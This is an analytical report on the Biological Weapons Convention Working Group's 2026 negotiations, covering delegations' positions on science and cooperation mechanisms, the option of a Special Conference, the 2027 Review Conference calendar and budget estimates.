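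Delegations also disagreed about which parts of the treaty the new group should examine. In February the United States proposed focusing on Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require states to destroy those they have. Many others objected. Some wanted the group to cover "all provisions of the Convention", which would let them examine whether exporting countries respect Article X. Others pointed out that states must also observe other prohibitions, such as Article III's ban on transfers. On 21 August the Netherlands proposed a compromise that used Article I's language on what is prohibited, and delegates then accepted almost all the remaining sub-paragraphs on the subjects for discussion. On 20 August the facilitator had still listed the possible legal status of any arrangements among the unresolved points.

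This dispute has also held up text that has little to do with verification. On 18 August, Russia would not agree to parts of the science annex unless other delegations confirmed paragraph 16 of Annex I, which it said they had already accepted informally. In February, paragraph 16 contained the phrase "possible legally-binding measures", although later edits may have changed the numbering. If it was still the same paragraph, an objection to verification wording was blocking a list of substitute scientists. Russia relaxed this condition later in the week, when the plenary accepted several science paragraphs.

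### Geography and gender

The draft contained three bracketed phrases on how states should choose the science body's experts, covering equitable geographical distribution, gender balance, and equal opportunities for men and women.

Niger wanted the membership to be "reflecting equitable geographical representation", because the existing phrase, "with due reflection of", required only an effort and Niger wanted a result. Algeria, China, Cuba, Iran, Panama, South Africa and Thailand supported a reference to representation. Positions on gender varied more. Russia and Iran preferred "equal opportunities", most of the others who spoke wanted "gender balance", and China could accept either. The United States wanted none of the bracketed wording, and when Meyer asked whether it could join the consensus, its delegate said that "regrettably" it could not.

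Pakistan proposed new language on the last day. Spain said that "gender balance" was already a concession on its part and that it would not dilute the term further. Panama said that deleting the references was unacceptable. Uganda's delegate said that the country has many disease outbreaks and that it did not want experts to discuss them without people from the affected regions. Pakistan asked only that its version go into the next draft as unagreed text, so that talks could continue from there.

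A compromise looks harder to reach here than in the dispute over the annual meeting. Vaguer wording might satisfy the United States, but Niger and Spain object to vagueness itself.

### Experts' interests and a set of guidelines

One of two less prominent disputes in August concerned a paragraph that would have each expert submit a statement of conflicts of interest. Canada, whose delegate had a scientific background, said such statements were routine in science and carried no stigma. The United States agreed and added that the best-qualified people often have interests to declare. Russia saw no need for the paragraph, arguing that the nominating government is responsible for its expert and that opponents could use groundless accusations to block the experts' work.

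Meyer kept asking what would happen to an expert who lied in the statement, and whether the group should punish the expert or the government. Australia thought the procedure was worth having even if nobody could enforce it. Poland said that the chemical weapons organisation's science board has a similar rule, and that Poland had seen no state abuse it. France wanted the statement to be required before appointment, and Peru wanted it required throughout the term as well. The United Kingdom suggested letting the body's chair review the membership of anyone who filed a false statement. India proposed making the statement a voluntary act of good faith, which Panama opposed because it would weaken the mechanism. CBW Events recorded the question as unresolved that evening, and its later reports on the session do not mention a settlement.

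The other dispute was over the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a voluntary code of conduct for scientists that China promotes. In earlier versions of the report, the Working Group would "endorse" them. China had agreed to weaken this to "acknowledge" but would accept nothing weaker. Iran suggested "take note", and the United States wanted to delete the sentence.

Delegates finished the section on confidence-building measures. Russia had pressed for a reference to earlier proposals, including its own on declaring military laboratories abroad. Peru drafted a paragraph balancing new reports against other voluntary steps. Iran and the United States asked for more time to consider it, and the plenary accepted it that afternoon.

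### What governments want

Delegates in the August plenaries argued mostly about wording and seldom explained their governments' aims, but their statements are still good evidence of what each government would accept.

**Russia** wants the Review Conference to keep control of the new bodies and wants consensus written into their rules. It opposes any growth in the annual meeting's role. It would like the science body to write fewer reports, and it treats the experts as the responsibility of the governments that nominate them. In February it pressed for a clear line between peaceful cooperation under Article X and emergency help under Article VII, which most delegations see as complementary. These positions do not amount to rejecting the mechanisms. Russia repeatedly offered to accept paragraphs if others compromised, and it drafted the sentence that resolved a disagreement over where the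 science bodies should meet. But it has used the rules to hold up the package before, for example by objecting to a Special Conference in 2024.

**Iran** puts cooperation first. It wants the obstacles to trade in biological equipment named and reported on. Like Russia, it would send the science body's advice through the Review Group to the Review Conference. It also submitted a working paper on attacks against peaceful medical and biological facilities, which it calls a violation of international law. In its closing statement, Iran drew attention to the paper again and congratulated the Chair on getting most of the draft agreed.

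The **United States** wants timely scientific advice, full disclosure by the experts who give it, and recognition that export controls serve security. It would limit the verification talks to the core prohibitions, and it opposes outside donors and any reference to gender or geography.

The United States has changed its position since 2022 on at least one issue and possibly three. Guthrie observed in August that its objection to outside donors appeared to be a change of national policy, and that the delegation had not made its concerns clear. On gender, Panama told the plenary that states had already accepted "gender balance" at the last Review Conference, where the United States was part of the consensus. The United States also joined the 2022 consensus on "possible legally-binding measures", a phrase it now questions, though questioning is weaker evidence of a change than refusing. Meanwhile,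 it has become more active on verification. CBW Events (2025) reported that in December 2025 it hosted a side event on a presidential proposal to use artificial intelligence for verification.

**China** advocates for Article X and its own guidelines, and was flexible on much of the rest. It suggested moving the disputed paragraph on the science bodies' meetings to another part of the text. Russia then turned that suggestion into agreed wording.

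**India's** aims include non-discriminatory verification, and it is somewhat cautious about who funds cooperation, but in August it spent more effort on finding wording that other delegations could accept. It asked delegations to separate their essential demands from their preferences.

**EU members** broadly agree on annual scientific reports and independent experts but differ on donors. The Netherlands made its funding conditional on the EU's. France and Sweden took opposing positions on the Steering Group and had to look for common wording. Spain led the defence of gender balance.

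**African and other developing states** are much less united than the dispute over exports suggests. India listed the participants in the small-group talks on sanctions as Cuba, Iran, Belarus and China on one side, and the United States, France, Australia, Italy and Germany on the other. When the text reached the plenary, Uganda, Côte d'Ivoire and Tunisia wanted broader or simpler wording and did not take up the Chinese and Iranian demand for a reference to Article X. African delegations were firmer and more united on representation, and Niger, South Africa, Algeria, Uganda and Togo all spoke for it. Panama's main concern in the science debate was that governments should not have to wait five years for advice.

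Explanations of why some governments hold out come mainly from observers. Guthrie wrote in February that just a few delegations were delaying progress, partly out of inertia from past positions. In August he noted that ministers from Iran and Russia, the two recent objectors, had met a week before the session and agreed to cooperate more closely in international forums, including the BWC. This may point to coordination, but the two did not always agree on wording in the August plenaries, where Russia's preferred text on transfers was closer to the American one than to Iran's. The United States also stood alone in August on donors and on representation, so the disagreement was not simply between Iran and Russia and everyone else.

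Guthrie also pointed to staff turnover. Before 2022, specialists put considerable effort into teaching diplomats how science advice works, but by February 2026 perhaps a handful of those diplomats were still attending. Some of the resistance to the science text may come from unfamiliarity, which can't be resolved in a week but is easier to resolve in a few months than a clash of interests.

### The December session

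The tenth session opened on 7 December 2026 with a video message from António Guterres. "Biological weapons could unleash a catastrophe from which the world never recovers," he said, in the English version carried by Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Chief Warns AI Boosting Biological Weapons Threat* (2026). He warned that artificial intelligence and advances in biotechnology were making it easier to obtain the means to develop such weapons, and he called for stronger controls. No delegation opposes stronger controls in general terms, so his message was unlikely to settle whether a group "may" or "will" write a report.

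As of 7 December, press accounts of his address gave no new figure for the agreed text and reported no movement on any of the disputes. It was also unclear then whether the autumn consultations had narrowed the differences over the fund and the other open issues.

The delegates have little time and a less convenient building than in August. UNODA's *Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention Tenth Session* lists two three-hour meetings a day, or thirty hours in all, which must also cover the formalities and the adoption of the report. The December session is back in the Tempus Building, a temporary structure that housed other recent sessions. In August the delegates had the Assembly Hall, with small rooms one floor below where the groups on each dispute could meet in parallel. Guthrie thought this made the small groups more effective than they would have been in the Tempus Building.

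## Calling a Special Conference

If delegations adopt the report on 11 December, a Special Conference is the first body that could act on it. States parties have held only one, in September 1994. They called it under a 1991 procedure that the Working Group's mandate also refers to.

### Who can call one, and at what cost

In 1991 the Third Review Conference set up a group of experts to study verification. Under the conference's *Final Document* (1992), the group's report would go to all states parties, and if a majority of them asked the depositary governments for a conference to examine it, "such a conference will be convened". The depositaries, which keep the treaty's official records, are the United Kingdom, the United States and Russia, and the text gives them no power to refuse. It requires a preparatory committee to meet first and leaves the conference to "decide on any further action",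 a phrase that paragraph 16 of the 2022 decisions also uses.

Requesting a Special Conference is the only step between recommendation and decision that does not need consensus. It requires a majority of all states parties, including those that never send a delegation. With 190 states parties, that means 96 requests, equal to seven in ten of the 137 delegations that attended the 2022 Review Conference.

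States can also agree among themselves to hold a conference. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 Review Conference, told the Working Group in August 2024 that the annual Meeting of States Parties could decide to do so (Bencini, *S&T mechanism*, 2024). That meeting has since struggled to function. Between October and December 2024, all three regional groups declined to nominate a chair for that year's meeting, and delegates found one only after it had opened. The meeting used about 25 minutes of its three days, according to Richard Guthrie's daily report for the non-governmental BioWeapons Prevention Project, *A minimal MSP and some reflections on the 2024 BWC meetings* (2024). Russia's procedural objections closed the 2025 meeting on its first day (BioWeapons Prevention Project, *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations*, 2025).

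The conference would be fairly cheap. The BWC Special Conference Preparatory Committee's *Estimated costs of the meeting of the Preparatory Committee* (1994) put the cost of the five-day preparatory meeting at US$148,930, or a little over twice that in today's dollars, with interpretation as the largest item. At that rate, a preparatory week and a two-week conference would now cost about a million dollars, though a conference that only had to adopt two finished texts could be shorter.

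In 1994 the secretariat proposed that participating states share the costs according to their UN assessments, as was usual for disarmament conferences. A Special Conference in 2027 would need a new budget, because the cost estimates approved in 2022 end in 2026.

### The conference of 1994

The experts' group, known as VEREX (short for "verification experts"), was open to all states parties and met four times between March 1992 and September 1993. Its task was to examine possible verification measures "from a scientific and technical standpoint", so it could not recommend a verification system.

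According to the Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts' *Report* (1993), VEREX identified 21 measures. Some could be carried out from a distance, such as government declarations, satellite surveillance and the monitoring of scientific publications. Others required access to a site, for example to interview staff, take samples or check equipment. The experts assessed how well each measure could distinguish permitted from prohibited work, what it would cost, and the risk it posed to commercial secrets. They then tested five combinations to see whether measures worked better together than separately.

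They also heard about two practice inspections, one by the Netherlands and Canada at a large vaccine plant and one by the United Kingdom at a pharmaceutical pilot plant. All three governments said the inspectors' access had not compromised commercial confidentiality.

VEREX concluded that no single measure could show whether a country was making biological weapons. But it found that some combinations of off-site and on-site measures could provide useful information, and that some of the measures would strengthen the Convention. The experts adopted their report by consensus on 24 September 1993. Whether to act on the report was a political question, which was the reason for holding a conference.

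The requests took six months to collect. In December 1993 the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to provide services for a conference if a majority wanted one, and on 25 March 1994 the depositaries told him that a majority did. Sixty-one states parties took part in the preparatory committee, which met from 11 to 15 April. Its chairman explained in the BWC Special Conference's *Summary Record of the 1st Meeting* (1994) that it dealt mainly with organisation and left substantive matters to the conference. The committee recommended using the Third Review Conference's rules of procedure and, partly because of cost, cut the conference from three weeks to two.

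The conference opened on 19 September and ran one day over. On Saturday 1 October, its 80 participating states parties went through the final declaration paragraph by paragraph. The BWC Special Conference's *Summary Record of the 8th Meeting* (1994) shows that the remaining complaints were minor. Indonesia regretted that "should" had replaced "shall" in one paragraph but accepted it. Nigeria thought delegates had left out an agreement that the new negotiating group would decide by consensus. The President, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, pointed to a paragraph he thought covered this. The conference then adopted the report without objection.

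A Special Conference had created the Ad Hoc Group to consider measures for a legally binding instrument. Many delegations hoped for a finished text by the Fourth Review Conference in 1996. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research organisation, that conference instead asked the group to finish before the Fifth Review Conference, due by 2001, and to submit its report to another Special Conference. The talks collapsed in 2001, before the group had a text to submit.

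The precedent shows that a majority request works, but not that it can overcome opposition. States had already adopted the VEREX report by consensus and agreed on what to do with it. They decided only to start negotiations, whereas a conference in 2027 would have to set up two bodies with staff, members and annual costs.

### The 2024 proposal and Russia's objection

On 8 December 2024 the Working Group's Chair, Frederico Meyer, circulated a draft decision for a Special Conference to establish the science and cooperation mechanisms, with terms of reference for each. He wanted the group to recommend it by consensus so that a conference could adopt it in 2025. Delegates were still negotiating the text in private on the evening of 12 December when Russia objected. The BioWeapons Prevention Project's *Approaching the endgame, but an abrupt halt to consultations* (2024) reports that the dispute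 was over whether paragraph 16 of the mandate applies to paragraphs 18 and 19, which deal with the mechanisms.

Russia's answer meant that the mechanisms would have to wait for the group's single final report on all seven topics. Meyer complained the next morning that delegates were being told "to finish every item on the agenda" first. The following week, 39 states set out the opposite view in WP.21, a working paper they submitted to the annual meeting.

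The text gives Russia's position some support. Only paragraph 16 of the mandate provides for a new Special Conference, and under it that conference receives an adopted report. The report must contain recommendations "according to its mandate", and it is fair to say that the mandate includes paragraphs 18 and 19. The 1991 procedure that paragraph 16 reuses was also written for a group that had finished its work.

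But the wording of paragraphs 18 and 19 supports the 39 states' position. Each paragraph is in its own section of the 2022 decisions, separate from the section that creates the Working Group and lists its topics. Each also makes its mechanism depend only on the group's recommendations, so a science body does not have to wait for agreement on other topics, such as national laws or confidence-building reports.

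The group's early practice fits that reading. In March 2023 it agreed by consensus on a schedule that set aside days for the mechanisms only in 2023 and 2024. The BioWeapons Prevention Project's *Chair’s proposal introduced in plenary and discussion of the ICA mechanism* (2024) takes this as a clear sign that states expected to settle the basic details by the end of 2024. Bencini, who presided when states adopted the contested text, also rejected Russia's interpretation. His opinion carries some weight, but he had been campaigning for an early conference since at least August.

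The text therefore supports the 39 states on the question that divided delegates in 2024. The group could recommend the mechanisms before finishing everything else, and states parties could then agree to hold a conference on them. The text does not clearly allow a majority to force such a conference before the group has adopted its report. This gap did not affect Meyer's plan, which relied on consensus throughout, so Russia could have blocked it by objecting.

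None of Russia's usual allies, including the other members of the BRICS group of emerging economies, publicly endorsed its position. Nearly 40 delegations spoke in the short plenary on 13 December, many to express regret.

WP.21 also lacked broad sponsorship. On CBW Events' list, 32 of the 39 sponsors were European, counting Cyprus and Georgia, including every EU member except Austria. The other seven were Australia, Canada, Japan, Samoa, South Korea, Timor-Leste and the United States. No country from Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, the Middle East, or South or Central Asia sponsored it, although the cooperation mechanism is meant mainly for developing countries.

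Those regions did not necessarily oppose the mechanisms. South Africa had spoken for the African Group in the debate on the cooperation mechanism a week earlier, and most speakers in that debate wanted prompt adoption. But these states did not formally support calling a Special Conference, and a majority request would need many of them to do so.

### Early adoption or a single package

Supporters of the 2024 plan called it an "early harvest". Bencini argued that the Working Group should not hold back issues that were close to agreement just because others were not. He warned that states might end up with nothing if they insisted on settling all seven topics together. He also thought "late harvest" would be a better name, because states had been discussing science advice for so long.

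Meyer's reason was more practical. He wanted to set up the two mechanisms with provisional mandates and use them to inform the rest of the negotiations, especially those on compliance and verification. He told the plenary that if the mechanisms had to wait for everything else, they would at best "be born old". Guthrie compared waiting for the full package to assembling a car without first testing the engine. A science body could have advised on which verification methods worked while diplomats were still deciding what to negotiate. Its members would also have found faults in its rules before the 2027 Review Conference, which could then have corrected them.

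Iran made the main argument for a single package. The BioWeapons Prevention Project reported that Iran said during the same session that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed". Iran also asked the group to carry out its mandate in a balanced way.

Western governments badly want the science body, and a country that wants something else from them has less to bargain with once they have it. Countries that want legally binding verification also have reason to worry, because two new bodies could make the Convention look repaired and verification seem less urgent. The early harvest did include a cooperation mechanism, which developing countries had sought for years, but it offered nothing on verification, emergency assistance or the Convention's institutions.

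Iran repeated in August 2025 that states should treat all parts of the mandate equally. In the BioWeapons Prevention Project's *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025), Guthrie asked what equal treatment could mean, since nobody had suggested that confidence-building, for example, needed a working group of its own. He answered that the package should include something on every topic.

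The draft now does that, and it includes the verification working group. In 2024 the early harvest was probably the better plan, because the mechanisms were much further advanced than the other topics and a trial run would have been useful. Now that delegates have provisionally agreed on more than 90% of a text covering all the topics, separating the mechanisms would save little time and would reopen the argument with Iran. There would again be a case for separating them if an unrelated dispute stopped the group from adopting its report.

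### Could a majority call one now?

If the group adopts its report this week, Russia's 2024 objection will no longer apply, because the group will have completed its work and Russia will have joined the consensus on the result. Any 96 states parties could then write to the depositaries to request a Special Conference.

On 13 December 2024 the United Kingdom, speaking also for the United States, acknowledged that a conference would be convened if a majority asked for one. Both countries are among the Convention's three depositaries. France said at the same meeting that it had prepared a declaration for states to sign, according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project's *Fifth Session closure* (2024). No conference followed, and the list of 2025 meetings agreed three days later did not include one.

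Even if all the sponsors of WP.21 signed again, supporters would need another 57 states, most of them from regions with no sponsors. The United States might not sign again, because it co-sponsored the paper under the previous administration and has objected to parts of the draft this year. Many small countries would have no strong reason to refuse, but they would still need instructions from their capitals, which someone would have to request.

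A request would be harder to justify without an adopted report. The British statement supports such a request, because the United Kingdom made it when the Working Group had no adopted report. However, Russia is also a depositary and could say that paragraph 16 did not allow the conference. Two depositaries would then be asking the UN secretariat to book a room while the third told it that the request was invalid. The General Assembly avoided this problem in 1993 by instructing the Secretary-General in advance. It can decide by vote, so supporters could ask it to do the same again.

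The conference would then probably end without a result, because it would meet under much the same rules as a Review Conference and with the same governments, at least one of which would have just blocked the report.

### The calendar

Guthrie wrote in August 2025 that the session then ending was probably the last chance to decide on a Special Conference, because one agreed later would fall so close to the Tenth Review Conference that it would offer little or no advantage.

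The intervals from 1994 support his claim. The conference opened 178 days after the depositaries reported that a majority had asked for it. The table applies that interval to four dates and assumes the Review Conference opens on 29 November 2027, about the same point in the year as in 2022.

| Date of decision or majority request | Special Conference opens | Lead over the Review Conference |
|---|---|---|
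| 13 December 2024, end of the fifth session | 9 June 2025 | more than 29 months |
| 22 August 2025, end of the sixth session | 16 February 2026 | 21 months |
| 16 December 2026, end of this year's annual meeting | 12 June 2027 | five and a half months |
| 11 June 2027, if requests take as long to collect as in 1993–94 | 6 December 2027 | none |

The third row is optimistic because it assumes that a majority of states write to the depositaries within five days of the report's adoption. If they took until the end of March, the conference would open in late September, two months before the Review Conference. States could try to shorten the 1994 interval, since the two annexes on the mechanisms are already worded as conference decisions. In 1994 the preparatory committee met less than three weeks after the depositaries' notice. But most governments would have to find money that is not in their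 2027 budgets, and a conference much before May seems unlikely.

An extra five months would still have some value. Guthrie reported estimates that the first phase of strengthening the Convention would cost two to three times its current budget, and he advised delegations to start warning their finance ministries. A decision in June would reach many of those ministries while they were preparing their 2028 budgets, but one in mid-December would come too late for most. The Review Conference would also have two fewer institutions to negotiate in its three weeks. If the Special Conference failed, states could try again in November, knowing exactly who had objected and to what.

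But governments would have to prepare for two conferences in one year, and some delegations already lack the staff to follow parallel meetings. A Special Conference could also reopen text the Working Group had just settled, and the Review Conference could then reopen it again.

A Special Conference called now is worth holding only if the Working Group adopts its report and the requests arrive by about January, and even then the gain is small. Most governments will probably prefer to wait for the Review Conference, and they may be right.

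### Postponing the Review Conference

Guthrie wrote that a late Special Conference could, in theory, also decide to delay the Tenth Review Conference, which would give the new bodies more time to work before the review. If the Special Conference met in June 2027 and the Review Conference moved to late 2028, the new bodies would have about 17 months to get started, and the science body might produce a first assessment in time for the review.

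The treaty does not appear to rule out a Special Conference. Article XII set a date only for the first review, five years after the Convention entered into force, and later conferences have each set the date of the next. In December 2025, delegates were still discussing whether to formally decide to hold Review Conferences every five years. The 2022 conference set the 2027 deadline, so another conference of all states parties could change it.

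A majority can call a Special Conference, but delaying the Tenth Review Conference would be much harder because past practice would require consensus. If the Special Conference dealt only with the two mechanisms, the other topics, including the verification working group, would have to wait until 2028. Iran rejected that sequence in 2024. A government that disliked the plan could also argue that paragraph 16 allows the Special Conference to act on the Working Group's report but does not mention moving a Review Conference.

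The secretariat's mandate also expires at the end of 2027, so the Special Conference would have to renew it and the fourth staff post, and approve a budget for 2028. If it also took up the verification group to satisfy Iran, it would do nearly all the work of a Review Conference except the review. States that could reach consensus on all of that in June could also reach it in November, without moving anything.

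## Adopting the package at the Tenth Review Conference

States parties decided in 2022 to hold the Tenth Review Conference by the end of 2027, so it is due to meet without anyone having to request it, whether or not the Working Group adopts a report. But when the Working Group's last session opened on 7 December 2026, governments had not set the conference's dates, and the Non-Aligned group, whose turn it is to preside, had not publicly named a candidate for president.

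### The year before the conference

The annual Meeting of States Parties on 14–16 December is supposed to set the dates, and it can probably do that even if it does nothing else. Because Russia has objected year after year to the terms on which observers may take part, the annual meetings since 2022 have done little more than schedule the following year's sessions, as CBW Events reported in December 2025. The 2022 conference authorised no annual meetings after this December's, so if delegates don't agree on dates there, they will have no later annual meeting at which to try again.

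The next step is a preparatory committee, which met on 26–27 April and 8–12 August before the 2016 conference, according to the BWC Review Conference's *Revised List of participants* (2016). Richard Guthrie assumes the same schedule for a Review Conference year, with administrative business in April and substantive work in August.

Preparations for the 2022 conference were less orderly. The committee's first session lasted one day, 20 December 2021, and attendance was sparse because of the omicron variant of COVID-19. Delegates could not agree on a chair, who would also have become the conference's president-designate, so the vice-chairs presided, according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project (BWPP). BWPP's *The conclusion of the PrepCom and some reflections* (2022) reports that they were still presiding on 11 April 2022, the last day of the second session, when the committee set the conference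 dates and appointed a president-designate. The conference opened seven and a half months later.

A president appointed late has less time for the most useful part of the job, which is privately finding out what each government will accept and drafting a text based on that. Governments struggled to find a chair even for the 2024 annual meeting, so a delay in 2027 would not be surprising.

Russia's dispute over observers could also disrupt the conference. According to the draft report of the BWC Meeting of States Parties, the rules of procedure that delegates failed to adopt in December 2025 were those of the Ninth Review Conference. Russia had accepted those rules in 2022. If it does not accept them again in 2027, the conference could spend its first days arguing about who may speak. The annual meetings have been unable to discuss anything of substance without agreed rules. Governments will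 get an early indication of whether Russia will accept the rules when the preparatory committee meets to recommend a draft.

### Three weeks, two negotiations

A Review Conference usually lasts about three weeks. Delegates adopt the agenda and rules, and governments then make general statements. After that, delegates work on two tasks largely in parallel.

At the review conference, a committee of all delegations goes through the Convention article by article and drafts a declaration on how each article has worked and what the parties understand it to mean. Separately, the president, usually with a few diplomats as facilitators, negotiates decisions on future work, including the next five years of meetings, the secretariat and the budget. The Working Group's package belongs with these decisions. On the last day, the conference tries to adopt the declaration and the decisions together in a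 Final Document.

The two jobs compete for the same delegates' time, and a dispute in one can stop the other. Disputes over current wars are most likely to arise in the review. Iran could easily propose a sentence for the declaration based on its August 2026 working paper on attacks against medical and biological facilities, and the United States, which went to war with Iran in February 2026, would probably refuse any version directed at itself. Either country could then withhold consent to the entire document over a dispute unrelated to science advice.

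In 2022 delegates got around this by dropping the declaration and keeping the decisions. They could do so again, but the last agreed understandings of the treaty's articles, which date from 2016, would then be about 15 years old when the Eleventh Review Conference met.

### Opening with an adopted report, or without one

If the Working Group adopts its report on 11 December, the president can put the annexes on the two mechanisms to the conference unchanged. To protect them, the president might try to get them adopted in the first week, before delegations start to quarrel over the review of the articles. Some delegations would probably resist, because a government that wants a particular sentence in the declaration has little reason to give up its leverage so early.

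Any government could also reopen the text, though it would have to explain why it no longer accepted what it had accepted a year before. That would be embarrassing but not unusual. At the 2022 conference, the United States advocated endorsing China's Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines. By December 2025, it would not accept a paragraph that endorsed them without mentioning any others, according to CBW Events' *The opening day of the Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). Governments could also change their positions on other passages before the end of 2027.

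If the Working Group adopts no report, the Chair's draft could come before the Review Conference only as a proposal from one or more states. The draft is a conference room paper, a type of working document that the UN does not usually post on its official documents server, and the Chair's job ends with the Working Group. The states proposing it would do best to recruit sponsors from every region, since an almost entirely Western list would repeat the weakness of the 39-state paper of 2024.

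Much would depend on why the group had failed. If delegates had run out of time with a few sentences unsettled and nobody opposed in principle, they could settle them in the August preparatory session or at the conference itself. NTI's *Risky Business*, written after the August 2026 session, treats running out of time as a real possibility and questions whether the progress made there was enough to complete the mandate on schedule. But if one government had refused the whole report on the last day, the conference would have to ask that government again a year later.

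Guthrie wrote in August 2026 that in that second case it was hard to see what the Tenth Review Conference could produce, because many states would not want to pay for four more years of a process that might lead nowhere. Leonardo Bencini, who presided over the Ninth Review Conference in 2022, told the August session that without agreement the process "risks imploding". He said states would return to their position in 2021 because they would not repeat the exercise they began in 2022.

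Bencini was trying to alarm delegates into compromising, and he also said he was optimistic. Delegates would still have the draft and four years of knowledge about what each government can accept. He is probably right about governments' patience, though. In 2022 a working group was a new idea that they could accept without conceding much, but by 2027 it would already have failed.

### Adopting part of the package

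A conference could legally adopt any annex or paragraph and leave out the rest. It could adopt the section on confidence-building measures, which delegates finished in August, and the plan to merge several databases into one online portal. It could also renew the secretariat's mandate and schedule more annual meetings. Few governments would object to these steps, but they would change little.

Adopting the science mechanism without the cooperation mechanism would be much harder. The link between them comes from the bargain in Article X, under which states that renounce biological weapons keep their right to share in peaceful biology. According to CBW Events, agreement on some form of cooperation mechanism was key to reaching consensus in 2022. Developing countries would therefore see a decision on science advice alone as a broken promise.

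The two annexes mirror each other because, as CBW Events noted in February, some delegates think the mechanisms need equal prominence.

Equal wording would not make funding for the two mechanisms equally secure. The science mechanism would draw mainly on contributions that every state owes, while the cooperation mechanism's projects would depend on voluntary donations. A developing country could vote for both and find in 2029 that the scientists were meeting on schedule but the cooperation fund was empty. Donor pledges before the conference would probably do more to keep the package together than further work on the wording.

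Leaving out the verification working group would cause a different problem, because it would make blocking the package easier to justify for governments that once blocked other work for lacking verification. Guthrie remarked that it would be odd for those governments to block a package that includes it. In August 2025 some delegates wanted one decision to create all three bodies, while others wanted to adopt the mechanisms first and take time to prepare the verification talks properly.

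The easiest cuts are those that shorten all the bodies' work by a similar amount. Delegates could reduce the number of meeting days, or create the bodies and leave some of their rules for later. The second option is tempting on the last night of a conference, and in 2022 delegates went further and promised the mechanisms without creating them. Leaving rules for later would work in 2027 only if delegates also agreed who would write them and by when. The annual meeting is the obvious candidate, but Russia wants to limit its powers.

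### Starting in 2028 or waiting until 2032

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, warned the Working Group in a video message on 8 December 2025 that failing to agree that week would probably delay implementation until "2028 at the earliest". Eight months later, the group's Chair, Frederico Meyer, spoke of 2032.

The warnings are compatible because Nakamitsu was describing what happens if the conference adopts the package in 2027 and the new bodies start as soon as they can. If the conference closes in December 2027, the UN can send out bills for the new bodies early in 2028 and must collect the money before those bodies meet. A first meeting in the second half of 2028 would be reasonably quick.

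Meyer worried that the Tenth Review Conference might adopt the package but only start a process, leaving the Eleventh to carry it out. He suggested that the group might have to find ways for the Tenth to put some decisions into effect immediately.

An oversight could delay the science mechanism's work by five years. Suppose the conference creates the mechanism in December 2027 and decides that only Review Conferences can appoint its experts. If nobody asked governments for nominations in the spring, the conference would have no list of names, and the appointments would have to wait for the Eleventh Review Conference. The same delay would occur if only a Review Conference could choose the themes the experts study and the Tenth failed to agree on them.

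Governments can avoid most of this by preparing. They can collect the first nominations before the conference opens, put the dates of the first meetings into the founding decision and approve the 2028 budget at the same time. They can also let the annual meeting, or an informal gathering of states parties like the one planned for filling expert vacancies, deal with whatever the conference leaves unfinished. Voluntary contributions may have to pay for part of the first year, because a December decision would come too late for most governments' 2028 budgets.

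The plan includes waiting until the 2030s for verification. Guthrie expects a "first phase of action" to start in 2027, with its results going to the Eleventh Review Conference. He hopes substantive negotiations will follow in a second phase. Immediate implementation would let governments start discussing verification in 2028, but not start negotiating a system.

### What the package would cost

The estimate Guthrie reported, two to three times the present budget, would be around US$4–6 million a year. In August 2025 the secretariat estimated that the verification working group would cost about $600,000 a year for twenty days of meetings, before any extra staff. Guthrie put that at roughly 30 per cent of the annual budget, which implies a present budget of about $2 million.

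On the current UN scale, the United States pays about 22 per cent and China about 20 per cent. Before the adjustment for the Convention's smaller membership, the two would together owe between $1.7 million and $2.5 million a year, and a country on the UN's minimum rate of 0.001 per cent would owe $40 to $60. Some of the new spending would replace what is now spent on the Working Group's fifteen meeting days a year, which end in 2026.

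These are tiny amounts for a security treaty, and Bencini complained in August 2025 of "a complete imbalance" between the risk and the money states had been willing to spend. But many governments apply a zero-growth rule to international budgets, and officials who enforce it see a budget doubling or tripling. Meyer tried to answer this concern in December 2025, saying that the percentages might "appear striking" but that the Convention's institutions would still be small compared with those for nuclear and chemical weapons.

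States also disagree about who should pay for what. Some funding arrangements are now in provisionally agreed text, while others are still proposals or current practice.

| Item | Source of money |
|---|---|
| Experts on the science mechanism's Reporting Committee | Assessed contributions |
| Temporary groups of experts on particular topics | Assessed and voluntary |
| Online portal for offers and requests | Voluntary to build, assessed to run (as proposed in February 2026) |
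| Cooperation projects | Voluntary fund |
| Workshops on national laws | Voluntary at present |

Assessed contributions are more predictable, and supporters argue that they give every state a stake in the result. But opponents pointed out, in a debate that CBW Events recorded, that developing countries would be contributing to their own assistance if assessed contributions paid for cooperation projects. Pakistan suggested "voluntary but assessed" contributions, in effect a suggested share for each state. Some delegates feared that the suggested totals would become upper limits.

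The secretariat would like assessed contributions to fund a core set of the workshops so that it can plan them in advance. Voluntary contributions already pay for some attendance. Five governments and the European Union helped 33 experts from developing countries attend the August 2026 session.

Arrears would matter more with a larger budget. If states failed to pay a tenth of their contributions, the shortfall would grow from about $200,000 to between $400,000 and $600,000. If the 5 per cent reserve in the Chair's October 2025 draft means 5 per cent of one year's budget, it would cover half of such a shortfall, or less than a quarter of a missed American payment. In August 2025 delegates broadly accepted moving the passage on arrears out of the section on cooperation, but had not agreed what to do about states that owe money. UNODA's *Latest Information* (2025) lists the UN's regular summaries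 of contributions, which delegates can use to see who is behind.

If the conference needs to save money, halving the verification group's meeting days is an obvious option. It would save perhaps $300,000 a year, more than most other single cuts, and would leave governments forty meeting days instead of eighty before the Eleventh Review Conference.

### Nine conferences

States parties have held nine Review Conferences. Seven adopted a declaration, and seven settled their next steps before closing, but not the same seven.

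| Conference | Declaration on the articles | Decisions on future work |
|---|---|---|
| First, 1980 | Yes | A further review conference |
| Second, 1986 | Yes | First confidence-building measures |
| Third, 1991 | Yes | Experts' study of verification; more confidence-building measures |
| Fourth, 1996 | Yes | Protocol talks to finish before the next conference |
| Fifth, 2001–02 | No | Suspended for a year, then three years of annual meetings |
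| Sixth, 2006 | Yes | Implementation Support Unit; new programme of meetings |
| Seventh, 2011 | Yes | New programme of meetings; database for cooperation |
| Eighth, 2016 | Yes | Programme left to the 2017 annual meeting |
| Ninth, 2022 | No | Working Group; two mechanisms promised; fourth staff post |

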